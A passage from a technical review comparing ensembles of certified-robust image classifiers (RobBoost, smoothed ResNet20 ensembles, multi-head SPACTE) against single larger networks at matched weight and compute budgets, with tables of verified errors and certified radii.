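The comparison with Large at 2/255 is the closest to an equal budget. RobBoost's eleven members have 2.6 million weights in total, counted from their layers, and Large has 2.5 million. Both used the same certified training method. Large's verified error is 2.2 points lower than RobBoost's and 4.3 points lower than the equal-weight average's. Its clean error is 2.5 points lower than RobBoost's, which is within sampling error if that figure comes from 256 images. RobBoost discards some members and keeps about 1.6 million weights, so it is the smaller classifier at test time, but choosing which members to keep requires training all eleven first.

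Zhang and colleagues also seem to have trained their networks better than Wong and colleagues did, even with the same method. If they trained the members of their sequential ensembles in the order listed, the first MNIST network has only about 50,000 weights. Its verified error at 0.3 was 39.8%, compared with 41.98% for the Large network from 2018, which has 2 million weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their first network is slightly bigger than Small and has a verified error 2.4 points lower. An advantage of 2 or more points from training alone could account for much of the 4-point gap at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't report the members' own errors at 8/255, which would settle this.

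MNIST shows a similar split between small and large perturbations. At a perturbation of 0.1, RobBoost's verified error is 4.47%, and the best Small network has 4.46% with about an eighth of the weights. At 0.3, RobBoost, with about 1.5 million weights, has a verified error of 36.61%, compared with 41.98% for Large. Perhaps 2 points of this roughly 5-point difference come from better training, which leaves about 3 for the ensemble.

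The ensemble therefore did best at the radii where a bigger single network brought little or no gain. If widening a network doesn't improve it, nothing is lost by using the extra weights for more members instead. At small radii, where the larger networks of 2018 did benefit from their extra weights, the ensemble did worse than the single network or only matched it.

### How much size helps one certified network

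Single certified networks have improved greatly since these experiments. At 2/255, the network that De Palma trained for certification in 2026 has a verified error of 35.6% and a clean error of 18.5%. RobBoost's errors are about 14 and 16 points higher. De Palma verified only 500 images, but the standard error of about 2 points is small next to these gaps. His network is much larger than RobBoost's pool, so the comparison isn't at equal parameter counts. Still, an ensemble of 2019 networks is no longer competitive, whatever advantage it had over the single networks of its time.

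At 8/255, a smaller single network has a lower verified error than RobBoost. A Lipschitz network with 0.7 million weights from Li and colleagues, one of the ten members of their ensemble, has a verified error of 70.46% on its own. RobBoost has 74.27% with twice as many weights. The clean errors, 59.17% and 60.94%, are too close to say which network is better. The Lipschitz network's lower verified error comes from its different kind of neuron.

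In the same experiments, larger networks did not always do better. Lipschitz networks with 7.7 and 26.8 million weights did no better than the one with 0.7 million, but a fully connected one with 123 million certified 5.6 percentage points more of the images. Its advantage may come as much from its architecture as from its size. How well an ensemble compares with a single network therefore depends on which of these networks is used.

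The effect of size also depends on the norm and the radius. For l2 perturbations of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the best Large network in Mangal and colleagues' table certifies 4.2 points more than the best Small one, and the ResNet certifies 1.4 points more than Large. On MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58, Large certifies only 0.6 points more than Small. *LipNeXt* has since scaled past the size at which earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving.

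These results make it hard to say how an ensemble compares with "a network four times the size". If the larger network uses an unsuitable design or training method, its extra weights can be useless or harmful. A convincing comparison needs a large network that clearly beats a small one under the same method. Of the single networks that could be compared with RobBoost on CIFAR-10, Large and the ResNet meet this condition at 2/255, and both beat RobBoost there.

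### Three or five small smoothed networks

The comparison is better controlled for randomized smoothing, because Horváth and colleagues trained both the ensembles and the single large network themselves. They compared ensembles of ResNet20 networks, which have 272,474 weights each, with one ResNet110, which has 1,730,714. The two designs have the same widths but different depths. Three ResNet20 networks have 47% of the weights of one ResNet110, and five have 79%.

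The paper concludes that three small networks are enough to beat the deep one under Gaussian training, and that five are enough under Consistency training, which penalizes changes of answer between noisy copies of an input. The table lists average certified radii on CIFAR-10, but the results for three networks at σ = 0.5 appear only in a plot.

| Training and σ | One ResNet110 | One ResNet20 | Three ResNet20 | Five ResNet20 |
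|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Gaussian, 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.534 | – | 0.615 |
| Gaussian, 1 | 0.532 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.546 | 0.528 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Consistency, 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.691 | – | 0.723 |
| Consistency, 1 | 0.778 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.779 |

With Gaussian training, the ensemble of small networks has clearly larger certified radii than the single large network, despite having fewer weights. It is also more accurate at radius 0, where five small networks label 80.2% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, compared with 77.6% for the ResNet110.

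But the extra depth of ResNet110 barely helped under Gaussian training. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a single ResNet20 did about as well as ResNet110, which has six times as many weights. The ensemble therefore again beat a large network that was little better than a single small one.

Consistency training does benefit from depth, and there the result is close to a tie. Five small networks lead by 0.001 at two of the three noise levels, while the average certified radius of single ResNet20 networks varies by about 0.005 between random seeds. The lead of 0.015 at σ = 0.5 is more substantial. Accuracy at radius 0 is lower for the five small networks at every noise level:

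| Consistency training, accuracy at radius 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet110 | 75.6% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| Five ResNet20 | 73.0% | 62.2% | 43.4% |

Each of these differences is close to the sampling error for 500 images, but all are in the same direction. At σ = 0.25, the five networks certify 1.2 percentage points more of the images at radius 0.75 but correctly classify 2.6 points fewer at radius 0. With good training, using several small networks seems to reduce clean accuracy somewhat and increase certified radii. Changing a single network's training settings can have the same effect.

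Five ResNet20s and one ResNet110 need almost the same compute. Certifying 500 images takes 4.12 hours with the ResNet110 and 0.825 hours with each ResNet20, or 4.13 hours for all five. Training the five ResNet20s one after another takes about 15% longer than training the ResNet110.

At ten times this compute, ten ResNet110 networks have a larger average certified radius than fifty ResNet20 networks in all six settings, for example 0.756 against 0.729 with Consistency at σ = 0.5. The two ensembles take almost the same time to certify the images, 41.2 hours for the ten deep networks and 41.3 for the fifty small ones. The deep networks have 17.3 million weights in total, and the small ones have 13.6 million. Averaging had already removed most of the variance it could, so the lower accuracy of each ResNet20 became the limit.

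Horváth and colleagues varied depth but not width. A ResNet20 slightly more than twice as wide would have about as many weights as five standard ResNet20s and need about as much compute. It would be a better comparison for the five networks than ResNet110, particularly for Gaussian training, where depth didn't help.

### Several heads on one body

Separate networks repeat much of the same early processing. *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) has five classifiers share the first part of a ResNet110 and gives each its own final part, or head. The ensemble averages the heads' scores on each noisy copy of the input, so the usual smoothing certificate applies.

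Their training method, SPACTE, tries to keep the heads from becoming copies of one another. A penalty pushes the weights of different heads toward being orthogonal. The heads also choose training images for each other:

1. Each head computes its average loss on several noisy copies of every image in the batch.
2. Images with a loss below a threshold count fully, and harder images count less.
3. The next head in the circle trains with these weights, and the last head passes its weights to the first.

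Using several noisy copies matters because an image with a small certified radius may look easy in one copy and hard in another. The head that does best on a batch gets most of the weight in the total loss.

The next table compares average certified radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in that order. SmoothMix is a training method that mixes images with adversarial examples.

| Base training | One network | Five separate networks | Five heads, SPACTE |
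|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450, 0.535, 0.532 | 0.530, 0.634, 0.601 | 0.537, 0.668, 0.656 |
| Consistency | 0.546, 0.708, 0.778 | 0.577, 0.741, 0.809 | 0.580, 0.745, 0.830 |
| SmoothMix | 0.545, 0.728, 0.826 | 0.585, 0.755, 0.831 | 0.589, 0.759, 0.870 |

The five heads beat the five separate networks in all nine cases, although four of the nine differences are below 0.005. The heads need 46% as much computation as the separate networks for each noisy copy. Certifying an image takes about 30 seconds with the five heads, 91 with the separate networks and 17 with a single network. With Gaussian training, training time falls by less, from 8.3 hours to 6.5.

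Most of the heads' advantage over separate networks seems to come from the training method. Fang and colleagues also trained five complete networks with SPACTE on top of Gaussian training. The average certified radii of these networks at the three noise levels were 0.535, 0.673 and 0.675, slightly worse than the heads at the lowest level and better at the other two. Sharing the first part of the network therefore saves computation with little loss of robustness, but doesn't make the ensemble more robust.

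Even without the circular training, five heads certified more images than one network. But the extra heads are large. According to the published operation counts, each needs about a third as much computation as a whole ResNet110. If a head is the last of the network's three stages, as this share suggests, it also contains about three quarters of the weights. Five heads and the shared part would then have about 7 million weights, four times as many as one ResNet110 and only a fifth fewer than five separate networks. A multi-head network can therefore save much more computation than memory.

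Fang and colleagues don't compare the five heads with a single-headed network that has as many weights or needs as much computation. Training one network better again improves robustness more than adding classifiers to a poorly trained one. A single Consistency network has a larger average certified radius than five heads with Gaussian training at every noise level. At σ = 1, the radii are 0.778 and 0.656.

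The five heads reach the paper's highest average certified radius, 0.870, with SmoothMix at σ = 1, but they make more errors on unmodified images than a single SmoothMix network. They get 38.4% right at radius 0, against 43.4% for the single network. They certify about as many images as the single network at radius 1 and 3.4 percentage points more at radius 2. With Consistency training, the five heads do better than the single network at both radius 0 (46.2% against 45.4%) and radius 1 (33.0% against 28.0%).

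### Splitting a budget for ordinary accuracy

Researchers have studied the choice between one large network and several small ones much more thoroughly for ordinary classification than for certified robustness. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) kept the total number of weights constant while changing the number of networks and their width. On CIFAR-100, one standard wide residual network got 80.6% of the test images right, while an ensemble of sixteen thinner networks with the same total number of weights got 82.52% right.

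The paper explains the choice by plotting accuracy against the width of a single network and against the number of networks of a fixed size. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten. While the single network's curve is still steep, dividing the budget among several networks makes each one much less accurate, and averaging can't make up the loss. Once that curve is nearly flat, making each network smaller reduces its accuracy only slightly. Several small networks therefore do better than one large network when the budget is large enough, which includes the usual sizes of standard networks.

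*On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) extends this result to a range of budgets and measures the quality of the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy. In one of its comparisons, the best split had more than one network at every budget, even those smaller than a single network of standard size. Training and running a moderate number of thinner networks was only somewhat slower than training and running one wide network.

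At equal computation on ImageNet, *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found that ensembles were more efficient than the largest single models, such as ResNet-152 and ResNet-200. Single models did better when little computation was available. The paper suggests that ensembles help at larger sizes because large models have little systematic error left, so most of their remaining error is variance, which averaging reduces. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) also argues for ensembles on grounds of efficiency. Horváth and colleagues cite 2021 work by Wasay and Idreos, who found ensembles more efficient than single networks in many settings.

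*On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2021) compared three ways to use a larger computing budget when the training set is small. Making a small residual network deeper was generally the worst choice, and making it wider was slightly better. Adding more small networks was best, and most of the gain came with the first five. If certified networks behave similarly, the ResNet110 that did worse than three ResNet20 networks was enlarged in the least effective way, by adding depth.

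The small networks can also be trained together. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) divided a network into parallel branches and averaged their log-probabilities during training. For a given number of weights, the branches had lower error than single networks on three image datasets. But the smaller branches used graphics processors less efficiently.

The theory of Dern and colleagues predicts a result closer to a tie between several small networks and one large one, but only when training is limited to the last layer. When all layers are trained, wide networks presumably keep some variation between runs that more width doesn't remove.

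These findings may not carry over to certified networks, whose errors have a different source. RobBoost's verified error at 8/255 is 74.56% on its training images and 74.27% on the test images. On MNIST at 0.3, the error is also slightly higher on the training images. A classifier that fails as often on its training images as on new ones is mostly too constrained to fit them, and averaging several such classifiers doesn't fix that. At 2/255, the training error is 2.2 points below the test error, so averaging can remove a little more variance, but a larger single network also has more room to improve.

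Smoothing is different because averaging also makes the networks' output vary less under noise, even when they fit their training images badly. This may be why several small smoothed networks beat a larger one with Gaussian training but roughly tied with it under Consistency training, which leaves less variance for averaging to remove.

### Distillation into one network

Training several networks can also serve to produce a single final network. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher, and only the student is needed afterward. De Palma's 2026 work on empirically robust teachers applies this to certified training. The teacher trains only against attacks, so it makes fewer mistakes than a certified network but has almost no provable robustness. The student learns from the teacher while also training on guaranteed bounds.

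Averaging the scores of the teacher and a certified network would also use what the teacher has learned, but the teacher's loose bounds would weaken the certificate of the average. A student can copy the teacher's useful features without this problem, because its certificate depends only on the student itself.

Distillation takes more training compute than training the student alone because it requires training the teacher first, but at test time it adds no weights, forward passes or ReLUs for a verifier to split. When weights or verification time are limited, an ensemble of two networks of the student's size has to perform well enough to justify using twice as much of either, while the distilled network only has to do better than the same network trained without a teacher.

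### The comparisons by budget

The table lists comparisons of several small networks with one larger or similar network. "Radius" is the average certified radius, and "M" means million weights. For RobBoost, the first figure counts the weights that remain after weighting. When the two sides of a comparison come from different papers, the test images or training runs may differ.

| Comparison | Ensemble | Single network | Outcome | Strength of the single network |
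|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobBoost and ResNet, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5M of 2.6M | 4.2M, reported as 40 MB | Ensemble lower by 4.0 points in verified error and 10.4 in clean error | Weak, barely better than a network a twentieth of its size |
| RobBoost and Large, CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Mangal and colleagues for Large) | 1.6M of 2.6M | 2.5M | Single network lower by 2.2 points in verified error, clean error within sampling error | Good for 2018, and clearly better than Small |
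| RobBoost and a Lipschitz network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Li and colleagues) | 1.5M of 2.6M | 0.7M | Single network lower by 3.8 points in verified error, clean error about equal | Different method, from 2021 |
| RobBoost and Large, MNIST, 0.3 | 1.5M of 2.4M | 2.0M | Ensemble lower by 5.4 points in verified error, clean error within sampling error | Worse than a much smaller network with better training |
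| Ten Lipschitz networks and one, CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Li and colleagues) | 7.0M | 7.7M | Ensemble lower by 3.9 points in verified error, but with a doubtful certified figure; clean error about equal | Weak, no better than one member |
| Three ResNet20 and one ResNet110, Gaussian training (Horváth and colleagues) | 0.8M | 1.7M | Ensemble has larger radius and lower clean error | Weak, about equal to one ResNet20 at two noise levels |
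| Five ResNet20 and one ResNet110, Consistency training (Horváth and colleagues) | 1.4M | 1.7M | Radius equal or slightly larger for the ensemble, clean error 1 to 2.6 points higher | Good, but deeper instead of wider |
| Three small networks and one ResNet110, MACER training (Liu and colleagues) | 1.1M | 1.7M | Radius about equal at σ = 0.5 | Published result |
| Five heads and one ResNet110 (Fang and colleagues) | 2.3 times the computation | 1.7M | Heads have larger radius in all nine settings, clean error higher in some | Good with Consistency or SmoothMix, but has a smaller budget |
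| Sixteen thin networks and one wide one, CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy (*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*) | Equal weights | Equal weights | Ensemble lower by 1.9 points in clean error, no certificates | Good, a standard wide network |
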